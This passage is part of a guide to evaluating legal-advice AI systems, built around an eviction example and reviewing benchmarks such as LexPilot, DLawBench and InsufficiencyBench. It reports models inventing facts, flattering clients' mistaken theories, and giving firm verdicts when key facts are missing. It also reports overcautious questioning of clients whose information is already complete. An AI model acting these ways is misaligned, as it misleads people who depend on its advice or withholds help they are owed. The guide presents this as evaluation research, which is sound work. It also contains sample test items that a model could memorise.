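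Some differences in the answers to the two versions will be random. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the same questions from a set of 500 based on real cases. The models' answers about which side should win sometimes changed, even on the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible. A tester should therefore run each version several times to measure how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

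The lawyer's wording of a question can also be unrepresentative. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts and found that the models' judgments varied with the phrasing of the question. Having two lawyers write separate versions of some questions would show how much the wording matters.

The report should give both scores and the number of pairs on which they differ. Suppose a system answers 200 pairs:

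| | Lay version right | Lay version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's version right | 145 | 23 |
| Lawyer's version wrong | 5 | 27 |

The system answers 168 of the 200 lawyers' versions correctly (84%) and 150 of the lay versions (75%). The gap is 9 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so wording almost certainly affects the result. The 23 pairs in the top right cell are the ones to read first, because the system evidently has the relevant legal information and fails only on the lay wording.

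Sapru recommends that a large gap should block a system's release. A minimum score on the lay versions is a better rule. A system that gets half the questions right in both versions has no gap, but it would still give the tenant bad advice half the time.

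## Testing how a system handles missing facts

Matched pairs test the effect of wording by holding the facts constant. But the tenant's own message, "my landlord says i have to be out by friday. can he do that?", leaves out how much rent the tenant owes.

A multiple-choice question can't leave out a fact like that, because it needs a single correct answer. If "The tenant's rent is one month overdue" were deleted from the earlier question, option C would be right for a tenant who owes nothing and option B for one who owes two months. A retrieval test could use the tenant's message, since articles 12 and 14 are relevant whatever the tenant owes. But a system would get full marks for finding both articles, even if it didn't notice that a fact was missing.

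Benchmark builders who filter real consultations may screen out the right reply when it is a question about a missing fact. The filtering instructions for *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented content in the work of legal AI agents, give an answer the lowest rating for structure if it contains neither a direct response nor a legal basis. A reply that only asks "How much rent do you owe?" would get that rating.

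Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, point out that LegalBench and four other well-known legal benchmarks are built on the assumption that each question contains enough information to answer it. Officials who decide real cases can't assume that, and in a study of American unemployment insurance that the paper cites, adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims.

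### Three kinds of missing fact

The user may have left a fact out, stated it vaguely, or have no way of knowing it.

| Kind of gap | What the tenant writes about the rent | Who can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Nothing | The tenant |
| Stated vaguely | "im a bit behind" | The tenant, with some arithmetic |
| Unknown to the user | "the council pays it straight to him" | The council or the landlord |

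A vague fact is probably the easiest to mishandle, because the message seems to contain the answer. "A bit behind" sounds like less than two months, but a tenant who owes ten weeks' rent might put it that way. A good adviser asks for the monthly rent and the total owed, then calculates how many months' rent is owed. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system that first has users select their location, which determines which law applies, and then asks clarifying questions with answer options. Options such as "less than two months" and "two months or more" would make the tenant's vague fact usable.

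If the council pays the rent, the tenant may not know that the payments have stopped, so the adviser has to say who to ask instead.

Afane and colleagues add that real gaps are often messier, with conflicting accounts or disputes over whether a fact is legally relevant. Clients can also be wrong about their own case. *DLawBench* tests this by keeping the client's beliefs separate from the court record.

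### Acceptable responses

A system can respond to a gap by asking, answering by cases, or explaining why no firm answer is possible yet. Asking works when the user knows the fact and is there to reply:

> How much is your monthly rent, and how much do you owe in total today? Has your landlord given you anything in writing, and if so, when?

Answering by cases gives a conclusion for each possibility:

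> If you owe two months' rent or more, he probably can. If you owe less, he can't, unless he gave you written notice at least 60 days before Friday.

LLeQA's reference answers, written by jurists, average 264 words for questions that average 15. Louis and colleagues explain that the answers often make up for missing information by covering every scenario, such as different ages, jobs or marital statuses. This suits a website, whose readers can't reply, but it becomes unwieldy when several facts are missing. Each unknown yes/no fact doubles the number of cases, so four would make 16.

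The third response is for facts the user can't supply:

> I can't tell you yet, because it depends on whether the council's payments reached your landlord. I'd ring the council today and ask for a list of payments, and I wouldn't move out before you have it.

A bare "it depends" shouldn't get credit, because it doesn't tell the tenant which fact is missing or how to find it out. A flat yes or no is worse, because it assumes the missing fact without saying so. With Friday so close, the best reply would probably combine the first two responses, so a scoring rule should accept a combination as long as the reply makes clear that the answer depends on the unpaid rent.

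### LexPilot's pilot studies

In the first of two pilot studies for *LexPilot*, 16 students each wrote to a legal assistant from memory about the same 50 Chinese judgments. Each judgment depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had marked the key detail for each point. The students without legal training conveyed 68.1% of these details, compared with 86.6% for the law students. At least one detail was missing from 176 of the 400 messages written by students without legal training (44%) and from 83 of the 400 written by law students (21%).

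The groups were small, and the students were recalling a stranger's case. Real tenants would remember their own cases better but might be too ashamed to mention the rent, so they could omit facts more or less often than the students did.

In the second pilot, three models answered the incomplete messages, and a fourth, DeepSeek-R1, sorted the replies.

| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
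|---|---|---|---|
| Openly says that information is missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives general advice that covers the different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice that ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the verdict outright | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

*LexPilot* emphasises the first row, in which models named the missing information only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. That is too harsh a summary, because the second row counts replies that answered by cases, which is also acceptable. Together, the two rows cover 39% of replies from GPT-5.4, 41% from GLM-5 and 32% from Kimi-K2.5, so most replies were still unacceptable.

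One of the messages came from a farmer whose neighbour's sheep had eaten the farmer's crops. The farmer took a sheep in return, the police mediated, and both sides signed a document. The neighbour then carried off 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 replied, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss." The reply included no question about what the document said, although the farmer might have agreed in it to give up the cornstalks.

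### The 432 paired consultations

The main benchmark uses 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 for each of 36 common types of dispute. For each judgment, a language model wrote two consultations between a client and a lawyer. Both have the same number of turns, but only one includes the facts that decided the case. Two legal experts wrote sample dialogues for the model to imitate, then corrected its output by adding facts to the complete versions and deleting leftover clues from the incomplete ones.

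Ten models each did three tasks:

- **Spotting incompleteness.** The model either predicts the outcome or asks for a missing fact, which shows whether it thinks the consultation is complete. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for complete and one for incomplete consultations. A coin toss would get about 0.5, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, got 0.72.
- **Asking a useful question.** The model knows that something is missing and has two attempts to ask about it. It succeeds if at least one question is relevant to the dispute and answerable from the case facts. Claude Opus 5 was again the best, succeeding in 74% of consultations.
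- **Predicting the judgment.** The model predicts whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims. The score, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and about 0 for chance agreement. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as much as confusing either with "partly supported".

For the third task, the models could ask a simulated client up to three questions. The client was a language model that played the person seeking advice and worked from a fixed set of facts. The table shows the prediction scores of three of the models, including their scores in two extra conditions in which the researchers controlled whether the questions brought out the missing facts.

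| Model | No questions | Questions that miss the decisive facts | The model's own questions | Questions that recover the decisive facts | Complete consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

The ten models scored on average 23.84% lower, in relative terms, after asking their own questions than on the complete consultations. Without asking any questions, they scored about 31% lower, so asking recovered only about a quarter of the loss from missing facts.

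Poor questioning does not explain the whole 23.84% gap. Even when the questions recovered every decisive fact, the three models in the table scored about 0.09 to 0.10 below their results on the complete consultations, which is roughly two thirds of the gap. Possible reasons are that the facts arrived piecemeal in a longer conversation and that the experts had added other case facts to the complete versions.

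Questions that missed the decisive facts did more harm than asking no questions, so a test shouldn't give credit merely for asking. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 when the simulated client first replied hesitantly or vaguely, and to 0.450 when the client first gave incomplete or mistaken information and then corrected it.

### Where LexPilot falls short

Each expert reviewed 216 of LexPilot's generated cases in 12 hours. That left three minutes and 20 seconds per case to check two dialogues, the extracted facts and the removal of personal details. Some of the incomplete consultations may therefore still contain a clue to the missing fact, and some of the complete ones may lack a fact.

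The incomplete consultations also omit only facts that matter, so a system never has to recognise that a missing fact is irrelevant, as it would if a tenant didn't say why they fell behind with the rent.

Court verdicts are a useful measure because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, and they show whether a system's questions improved its conclusion. But a verdict also depends on the evidence and the other side's arguments, and the best score was only 0.65 even with the complete consultation. A verdict also can't confirm advice to settle, which may be the best advice. Every client in LexPilot is a plaintiff, so it doesn't test advice for defendants, such as a tenant whose landlord has gone to court to evict them and who needs to know what to do within days.

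The instructions for LexPilot's main tasks allow a model only to predict the outcome or to ask about one missing point. The tasks therefore don't measure how well a model answers by cases, giving the outcome for each possible version of the missing fact. That was a recognised response in LexPilot's second pilot.

### Asking too much and too little

LexPilot's score for spotting incompleteness combines two errors with different consequences. Claude Opus 5 drew a conclusion too early in 16% of the incomplete consultations and asked an unnecessary question in 39% of the complete ones. The first error is worse for the tenant, who might leave a home they could have kept. But the second can also do harm, since a frightened person who keeps getting questions instead of an answer may give up.

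Afane and colleagues found the opposite tendency in 250 questions on Colorado unemployment insurance, 56% of which lacked a critical fact. With an ordinary prompt, four AI systems got 84% to 90% of the complete questions right but recognised only 15% of the incomplete ones on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The systems were less likely to notice a single missing fact than several. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the cases with four missing facts but only 30% of incomplete cases overall.

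Detailed instructions to hold back when facts were missing raised GPT-5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered its score on complete ones from 85% to 68%. Whether the instructions help overall depends on p, the share of messages that are incomplete. The model responds correctly to 0.85(1 − p) + 0.30p of all messages without the instructions and 0.68(1 − p) + 0.90p with them, so they help when p is above about 22%. That threshold is lower if a wrong verdict counts as worse than an unnecessary question. In LexPilot's first pilot, 44% of the lay messages lacked a key detail, so caution seems right for a service that advises the public.

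Afane and colleagues also built a method that avoided this trade-off on their test, scoring 89% on both kinds of case. It lists what the law requires, checks each requirement against the stated facts, and has a final reviewer decide whether any gap matters. Because the same researchers built the method and the test, and both cover one area of one state's law, a developer should try the method on other areas before relying on it.

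*InsufficiencyBench* (2026), a test annotated by practising attorneys, suggests that the problem is widespread. It has 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions with something missing, covering 24 American jurisdictions. Ten leading models had to identify what was missing. The best F2 score was 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44, so a typical model overlooked more than half of the missing elements. Models either hedged on everything or based their answers on invented assumptions. These scores are much lower than LexPilot's 74%, probably in part because a model needs to ask only one good question to succeed in LexPilot.

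### When part of the law is missing

An assistant may have all the client's facts but only part of the law. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) test this in *Beyond Case Law* with SearchFireSafety, a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety rules. They chose pairs of provisions in which the first relies on the second for a detail, and had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that can't be answered without both.

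For example, one rule classes a floor as windowless if its openings make up no more than 1/30 of the floor area. The question asks which definition of floor area to use, which is given in a separate building decree. A model should choose the area enclosed by the centrelines of the walls if it receives both texts, and "Cannot be answered with the given information" if it receives only the rule.

The researchers started with 5,091 draft questions. They removed 1,076 that could be answered from the first text alone, 58 that couldn't be answered from both texts together, and others that were badly formed. On the remaining 3,395, five models got 79% to 86% right when given both texts. When given only the first text, GPT-4o correctly declined to answer 72% of the time, and the other four did so 43% to 54% of the time. Extra training on legal texts made two of the models better at answering with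 both texts but worse at declining, so a model trained on law isn't necessarily safer.

SearchFireSafety is easier than real advice because the prompt includes a "cannot be answered" option and instructions for when to choose it. It can also unfairly penalize a model for answering correctly from memory instead of declining, since GPT-4o got 67% of the questions right without any text. The test therefore measures whether a model stays within its sources, which isn't quite the same as whether its answer is right. The models tested are also now old.

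*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) builds a similar test from Korean legal consultations. The model receives all the statutes it needs, only some of them, or only plausible but wrong ones, and must pick the missing statute or answer that none is missing. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, was right 97% of the time with all the statutes, 65% with only some of them, and 76% with only wrong ones. These figures are rough because the 279 questions come from only 22 consultations, but they suggest that finding only some of the relevant statutes may be more dangerous than finding none.

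A tenancy version should test each article separately. Article 12 is the harder case because nothing in its text suggests an exception, so the system has to search further or warn the tenant that exceptions may exist.

### Making an incomplete item from a complete one

The lay message from the earlier matched pair is a good starting point:

> my landlord put a letter through the door monday saying i have to be out by friday. im a month behind with the rent cos they cut my hours. can he do that?

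1. List the facts and change them one at a time. If the tenant is two months behind, the answer changes from no to yes, so the arrears are decisive. If the tenant fell behind because of illness instead of shorter hours, the answer stays the same.
2. Delete one decisive fact and anything that hints at it. Here the cut in hours has to go too, because it suggests unpaid rent. What remains is "my landlord put a letter through the door monday saying i have to be out by friday. can he do that?"
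3. Give the new message to two lawyers who haven't seen the original. Keep it only if neither can settle the answer and both name the same missing fact. Expect to discard some items, as Chae and colleagues did with about a fifth of their drafts.
4. Write the reference answer as a short list: the missing fact, the conclusion for each value it could take, and the responses that count as acceptable.
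5. Make a control item by deleting an irrelevant fact instead. If the tenant says they are a month behind but not why, the answer is still no, and a system that holds back its answer to ask for the reason is asking too much.
6. Add a vague version ("im a bit behind with the rent") and one with a fact the tenant can't know ("the council pays my rent straight to him"). For the second, asking the tenant for the amount owed shouldn't count as enough.
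7. Make some items with one missing fact and others with several, and report them separately, since a single gap is harder to notice.

The results should include the share of incomplete items that got an acceptable response and the share of complete and control items that got a direct, correct answer. Each share has its own margin of error, so the test needs enough items of each kind.

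## Testing a whole consultation with simulated clients

A test item with a missing fact tests only one reply. In a consultation, the tenant answers the adviser's question, the answer raises another, and the adviser finally has to say what to do. Testing the whole exchange requires someone to play the tenant. An assessor plays the client in the solicitors' exam for England and Wales, while benchmark builders usually use a language model, called a simulated client.

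The main attraction of simulated clients is that they save labour. *DLawBench*, published in June 2026, pairs each of its 461 Chinese and American court cases with four styles of client and tests 26 models, for a total of about 48,000 conversations. If people played the clients and each conversation lasted 25 minutes, like the interview in the solicitors' exam, they would spend about 20,000 hours doing so.

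### How the test works

1. The tester writes a hidden case file. It records what happened, what the client believes happened, and what a good adviser would ask and conclude.
2. A language model receives the client's side of the file, with instructions on how to behave.
3. The system under test receives an opening message and asks questions, up to a fixed number of turns.
4. The system submits a final memo with its analysis.
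5. Judges compare the conversation and the memo with the file.

The turn limit makes conversations comparable and stops a system from asking questions indefinitely. The memo requires the system to state its conclusions, because a transcript shows what it asked but not how it interpreted the answers.

Here is a short file for the tenancy problem. This tenant owes two months' rent but thinks the deposit covers one of them.

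| Fact | What the client believes | What a court would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "he put a letter through the door monday saying out by friday" | The landlord gave written notice on Monday to end the tenancy on Friday |
| 2 | "i missed last month and this month" | Two months' rent is overdue |
| 3 | "he's got a month's deposit off me so im only a month behind really" | The deposit is not rent and does not reduce the arrears |

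The third fact is disputed, meaning that the court would reject the client's version. The simulated client will say in good faith that they are a month behind. This mistake decides the case, because article 14 applies once the arrears reach two months. The adviser can catch it only by asking which payments the client missed.

*DLawBench* has 5,532 such pairs of facts, of which 3,800 are disputed. A language model drafted the facts from each court opinion, and 25 legal annotators corrected them and rewrote the client's version in colloquial language. The annotators had to leave enough undisputed facts in each file, such as fact 2 here, for an adviser to discover the client's mistakes.

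Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the client and sees only the client's beliefs. It is told to give two or three short sentences at a time, reveal a fact only when the lawyer asks about that topic, and say so when the client doesn't know something. The tested model, playing the lawyer, starts with only the client's opening statement and the name of the country whose law applies. It has at most ten turns with the client before it must submit the memo.

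### Scoring the questions and the memo

Three language models act as judges and read the file, the conversation and the memo. No judge marks a model from its own company. For part of the marking, the judges use two rubrics, each with about seven items per case. One lists questions the adviser should ask, and the other lists legal points the memo should address.

| Ability | Score | What it measures |
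|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Fact Coverage | The share of facts in the file that the memo discusses, rightly or wrongly |
| Information gathering | Inquiry | The share of the listed questions that the system asked |
| Legal reasoning | Fact Resolution | The share of all facts that the memo discusses and treats as the court did |
| Legal reasoning | Issue Resolution | The share of the listed legal points that the memo addresses |
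| Claim support | Fidelity | The share of the memo's claims that have a basis in the conversation or the file |

The average of the two information-gathering scores is Elicitation, and the average of the two reasoning scores is Resolution, which determines the ranking.

Suppose the tenancy file lists two questions, one about the missed payments and one about the deposit terms in the tenancy agreement. It also lists two legal points, that the deposit doesn't count as rent and that article 14 therefore applies. A system asks only about the missed payments and receives all three facts. Its memo reports two missed payments, subtracts the deposit, and concludes that the landlord must give 60 days' notice.

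Elicitation is 0.75, the average of Fact Coverage (3/3) and Inquiry (1/2). Resolution is 0.33, the average of Fact Resolution (2/3) and Issue Resolution (0). Fidelity is 1, because every factual claim in the memo comes from something the tenant said. The tenant could lose their home on Friday by following this advice, so a buyer should look at Resolution before the other two scores.

Two of the scores also measure something slightly different from what their names suggest. Fact Coverage is based on the memo, so a system that learns a fact but leaves it out of the memo loses the mark. Under Fidelity, a claim can be supported by either the conversation or the hidden file, so a system that assumed two months of arrears without asking would get credit if the file happened to show the same amount.

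The memo is also a legal analysis rather than a message to the client, so it can't show whether a tenant would understand the advice. A tester of a public service should ask for the message the tenant would receive.

### What the models achieved

| Model | Fact Coverage | Inquiry | Fact Resolution | Issue Resolution | Resolution | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.562 | 0.934 |
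| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.472 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.418 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.349 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.268 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first, scoring 0.562 for legal reasoning (Resolution) and 0.837 for Fact Coverage. These scores aren't directly comparable because Resolution also includes the list of legal points. Fact Resolution is a fairer comparison with Fact Coverage because both use the same facts. Out of every 100 facts, GPT-5.5's memos left out about 16, mishandled about 25 and got about 58 right. It lost more marks by misjudging what the client said than by failing to find it out. This pattern was stronger for Grok 4.1 Fast, which discussed but mishandled about 36 facts in every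 100.

A useful baseline is a system that discovers every fact and repeats the client's version. It would score 1 for Fact Coverage and about 0.31 for Fact Resolution, because the court accepted only about 31% of the clients' versions. GPT-5.5 scored well above that on Fact Resolution, at 0.583. Even if it was right about every fact on which the court accepted the client's version, it must have corrected roughly two fifths of the rest.

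LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, came last of the 26. But in *LexPilot* it was better than five general open models at judging whether a consultation was complete, so being good at one step doesn't guarantee being good at the whole consultation.

It is hard to say how bad 0.562 is. *DLawBench* gives no scores for human lawyers interviewing the same clients, and the top of the scale may be impossible for anyone to reach. One inheritance dispute lists 15 questions, several with four or five parts, but the interview has only ten turns and the client answers in two or three sentences. The leaderboard is from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

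The scoring doesn't penalise unnecessary questions. A system can ask about every conceivable document until it reaches the turn limit, while a tenant with four days left might give up after the fifth question. A tester can fix this by recording how many questions the system asked before it gave any usable advice.

### Four styles of client

The styles come from a psychological model that describes people by how much they take charge and how warmly they deal with others. The case file stays the same, and only the client's manner changes. The replies in the last column are invented for the tenancy file.

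| Style | Instructions to the client model, in brief | Reply to "How much rent do you owe?" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Calm and organised, trusts the lawyer, gives what is needed | "Two months. But he's holding a month's deposit, so I make it one." |
| Dependent | Anxious, knows nothing about law, drifts off the point | "im not really sure, is it bad if its over a month? i had to get a new fridge" |
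| Withdrawn | Distrustful, gives the minimum, dodges sensitive questions | "a bit" |
| Adversarial | Blunt, dislikes questions, pushes their own view | "One month, he's got my deposit. He gave me four days, that's the point." |

Models did worse with Dependent and Withdrawn clients than with Cooperative ones. Most of the drop was in information gathering, and this also weakened their legal reasoning. Results with Adversarial clients were much closer to those with Cooperative ones. One likely reason is that clients reveal facts as they argue. For example, the angry tenant in the table mentions the deposit, which is the clue the adviser needs.

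Models do worse when clients most need guidance, which the researchers call a paradox. The drop may not be so surprising, since any interviewer will learn less from a simulated client instructed to say less. Without human scores, we can't tell whether models' performance drops more than a lawyer's would. Even so, a test with only cooperative clients overstates how well an assistant will do, because people facing eviction are often anxious or ashamed.

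Withdrawn clients can also lead models to invent facts. In one case, a client complained about an online post showing a child's photograph but avoided saying whether the face was masked. Kimi-K2.6 assumed the child was identifiable and wrote a confident claim for deletion, an apology and damages. It scored 0 on both reasoning measures. A model would make the same mistake with the tenant who says "a bit" if its memo assumed less than two months.

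### Accepting the client's mistaken theory

A client's mistaken belief can do more damage than a missing fact because it can misdirect the whole interview. In one *DLawBench* case, a factory worker signed a 4,000-yuan settlement on the day of leaving hospital and believes it is invalid because the factory applied pressure. The appeal court rejected the claim that the agreement was invalid but revoked it as grossly unfair, because the worker had signed before any disability assessment and for far less than the statutory benefits. The difference matters because a claim to revoke has a one-year time limit. Olmo 3 32B Think, a small open model, stuck to the invalidity theory and misreported the payment as 40,000 yuan.

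Stronger models make the same kind of mistake in more polished work. Another client claimed that their employer had underpaid their bonus by classing them as an accountant instead of a deputy manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked sensible questions, discussed 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But it based its memo on unpaid wages and an unauthorised change of job, without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. It treated 10% of the facts as the court did and addressed none of the listed legal points.

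The researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, and it can affect the AI's questions as well as its conclusion. "Do you have a receipt for the deposit?" helps the tenant build the case they already believe in, while "Which months' rent haven't you paid?" tests that case. Both look like careful fact-finding in a transcript, so counting questions would not distinguish them.

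There is good evidence that models are sycophantic, but only weak evidence of how often. The researchers chose the detailed cases as illustrations, and they treat high coverage with low resolution as the general sign of sycophancy. But that gap also includes ordinary legal errors, which a model might make even if the client had no theory.

A tester can check whether the client's theory caused an error by running each file twice. In one version the tenant says "im only a month behind really", and in the other they report the two missed payments and the deposit without drawing any conclusion. If the system applies article 14 correctly only in the second version, the client's theory probably caused the error.

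Some case files should also have a client who is right. *DLawBench*'s annotators picked clients whose position the court had at least partly rejected, so habitually contradicting the client helps a model's score there. If a tenant really is one month behind on rent and correctly insists that the landlord must give 60 days' notice, the model should confirm it.

### What other benchmarks let a tester vary

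*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduces J1-ENVS, which also uses simulated people. It has 508 scenarios from Chinese practice, but only 62 are consultations about a specific incident. The rest cover general legal questions, drafting and court hearings.

| Benchmark | Who plays the client | What a tester can vary | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DLawBench* | A language model | The client's style, with the case held constant | Every client is partly wrong |
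| J1-ENVS, by Jia and colleagues | A language model | The type of task, the client's personality, the model that plays the client | Each client has one personality, so case and personality change together |
| *LeCoDe* | Real clients on live streams | The choice of recorded case | The recording has no answer to a question the lawyer didn't ask |
| *LexRAG* | A script by legal experts | The retrieval method and the model that answers | The client's next question is the same whatever the system says |

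In J1-ENVS, the simulated client starts with a list of topics and keeps asking until the system has addressed them all or ten rounds have passed. This tests whether the system can find out enough to answer, but the client has already chosen which topics matter. On yes/no topics in consultations, the best of 17 models scored 58.3 out of 100, while random guessing would average 50 if every topic came up. The models scored higher on general legal questions, up to 72.5, but because the questions differ, the need to interview the client may not explain the whole gap.

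*LexRAG* has 1,013 conversations of five questions each. Developers can use it to check whether a search still finds the right article when a tenant's third message just says "what if i pay him tomorrow?" It can't test clarifying questions because it has no client to answer them.

*LeCoDe* has the most natural clients. Its 3,696 recorded consultations average about 30 turns, or about 15 exchanges if each message counts as a turn. *DLawBench* allows ten, so real interviews may need more questions than it permits.

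### Are the clients lifelike?

Simulated clients are probably too coherent. *DLawBench* instructs its clients to remember the whole conversation and keep their answers consistent. The Dependent client is supposed to talk in circles, but only for two or three short sentences. The researchers acknowledge that real clients may also change manner during an interview, for instance by being open about the facts and evasive about anything shameful.

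Some simulated clients also know too much law. In a printed American example, the client's opening message describes "a civil rights claim against a municipality". A later entry compares police enforcement with property interests that the Supreme Court has recognised in welfare benefits. The annotators had automated checks for legal jargon in the client's messages, but the example still reads like a lawyer's brief. Such a client has completed stage 2 of the consultation before the adviser asks anything.

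In another respect, the simulated clients are less forthcoming than real people. The inheritance client says only that their father has died and the family disagrees about the estate, then waits to be asked about 15 facts. The lay students in *LexPilot*'s pilot put about two thirds of the key details into a single message. Many real tenants would likewise mention the boiler, the argument on the stairs and the missed rent without being asked. The adviser would then have to recognise that the missed rent matters, a skill that clients who only answer questions don't test.

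These faults push the score in different directions, so a buyer can't correct for them by knocking off a few points.

### Cases that reach court

A benchmark built from judgments excludes tenants who move out before a court rules, and *DLawBench*'s choice of cases narrows the sample further. Its American cases all come from federal courts, the largest share from the Supreme Court. Its Chinese selection favours recent and higher-court decisions, and each Chinese judgment had to contain at least eight usable facts.

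Eviction cases in the United States normally go to state courts, so the 20 American property cases are a poor sample of tenants' problems. The Chinese part has 12 cases on real estate, land and construction. GPT-5.5 scored 0.527 for Resolution on the American property cases and 0.639 on the Chinese group, but neither score is much evidence of how good its eviction advice is.

Cases that go to higher courts are also close ones, so it is harder to call the client mistaken. In the American example, the client argued that the police had a duty to enforce a restraining order. The federal appeals court accepted a version of that argument before the Supreme Court rejected it, yet a memo that supports the client's theory loses marks. Good advice would explain that the question is unsettled and the argument could fail. A tester who uses appeal cases should write the rubric to reward that answer.

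Most tenants need more ordinary legal help. Simulated client files for them could come from a lawyer's account of routine cases, including ones that ended with a phone call to the landlord. A second lawyer, instead of a court, can confirm the correct outcome.

### When the client model makes the mistake

Suppose the tenant's file lists two missed payments, but the client model answers "just the one". Even if the system gives correct advice based on that answer, it loses points for the client model's error. In a file with the average 12 facts, missing one lowers Fact Coverage for that conversation by 0.083. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differ by only 0.014 across the whole benchmark.

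Random errors of this kind lower every system's score but mostly don't change the ranking, whereas systematic errors can. For example, if the client model tends to answer only the first of several questions, the test penalises systems that ask three in one message. The limit of two or three sentences could easily cause this.

Jia and colleagues tested whether the choice of client model matters by running J1-ENVS twice, once with GPT-4o playing the other roles and once with Qwen3-32B. The scores changed, but the five systems they compared finished in the same order. This supports using simulated clients to compare systems more than it supports trusting any one system's absolute score. The five systems also differed quite a lot in strength, and the order of two closely matched systems could still change with the client model.

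*DLawBench* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulate every client. That model was also one of the 26 tested as lawyers, so in some conversations the same model played both lawyer and client. The researchers excluded judges from the tested model's own company but had no such rule for the client. It is unknown whether this helped Claude models, and testing with a second client model from another company would settle it.

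The simplest safeguard is to check every client reply against the file once the test is over, rerun the conversations in which the client contradicted the file, and publish the error rate.

### Checking a simulator against real consultations

For *DLawBench*, annotators with legal backgrounds saw four anonymous excerpts from the same case and had to match them to the four client styles. Three annotators labelled each of the 280 excerpts, and 96.9% of their labels were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. The styles are therefore distinct, but this doesn't show that they are realistic. An exaggerated client, such as a withdrawn one who answers "a bit" to every question, would be easier to identify than a real person.

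Ten legal experts also checked the model judges on 422 rubric items and agreed with them on 95.5%. The check covered the questions asked and the legal points addressed, but not Fact Resolution, which makes up half of the 0.562 score.

Jia and colleagues checked whether the simulated people behaved consistently. GPT-4o scored their consistency at 90 to 95 out of 100, while human raters scored it at 74 to 76. The researchers conclude that the simulation is reliable, but the human scores seem to cast doubt on that. GPT-4o rated every conversation and the humans rated only 20 per scenario, which might explain a few points of the gap but hardly all of it.

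*LegalWorld* (2026), which simulates a case through the stages of litigation, found the opposite. The researchers conclude from 18,992 ratings by 217 people with legal backgrounds that the model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was if anything too strict. A model can thus rate a simulator too generously or too harshly, and human ratings are needed to tell which.

Simulated clients can be consistent, distinct and procedurally correct but still unlike real ones. To check how realistic they are, a tester needs transcripts of real consultations, with the clients' consent. Legal-aid interviews are the best source. *LeCoDe*'s live streams are easier to get, but they probably include few withdrawn clients, because the people in them were willing to discuss a dispute in front of an audience.

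1. Write a case file from each transcript, listing the facts the client gave at any point.
2. Show the client model the real conversation up to one of the adviser's questions, and have it write the next reply. Repeat for every question. Starting each time from the real conversation stops one odd reply from spoiling the rest.
3. Compare the two sets of replies. Count the key facts in the first message, the facts that clients volunteered, the contradictions, the answers of "I don't know", and the words per reply.
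4. Show pairs of real and simulated replies to people who interview clients for a living, and ask which is real. With 200 pairs, a result between 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing.
5. Adjust the instructions and repeat with transcripts that played no part in the adjustment.

The third step is the most useful because it shows what to change. If 40% of real tenants mention their arrears in the first message and the simulated ones never do, the tester can put the arrears into 40% of the opening messages. The fourth step can mislead on its own, since each reply may sound natural even when the simulated client reveals facts too slowly or too fast.

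Finally, volunteers can play the client in some of the case files and consult the same systems. If the systems rank in the same order as they did with the simulated client, the simulation is good enough for comparing them. Fifty 25-minute conversations take about 21 hours per system.

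## Grading open-ended legal advice

Written advice from a simulated consultation is harder to grade than a multiple-choice answer, because two correct replies to the same tenant may be worded very differently.

### Word-overlap scores

The cheapest method is to compare the system's answer with an expert's reference answer and count the words they share. Three scores are common:

- BLEU measures how much of the system's answer also appears in the reference, counting single words and runs of up to four. It takes marks off answers that are shorter than the reference.
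- ROUGE began as a measure of how much of the reference appears in the answer, though papers usually report F1. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.
- METEOR also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word, and gives recall more weight than precision.

Suppose a tenant who is one month behind on rent asks whether they have to leave on Friday. The reference answer is "No. Your landlord must give you 60 days' written notice."

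| System's answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU, single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "Yes. Your landlord must give you 4 days' written notice." | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
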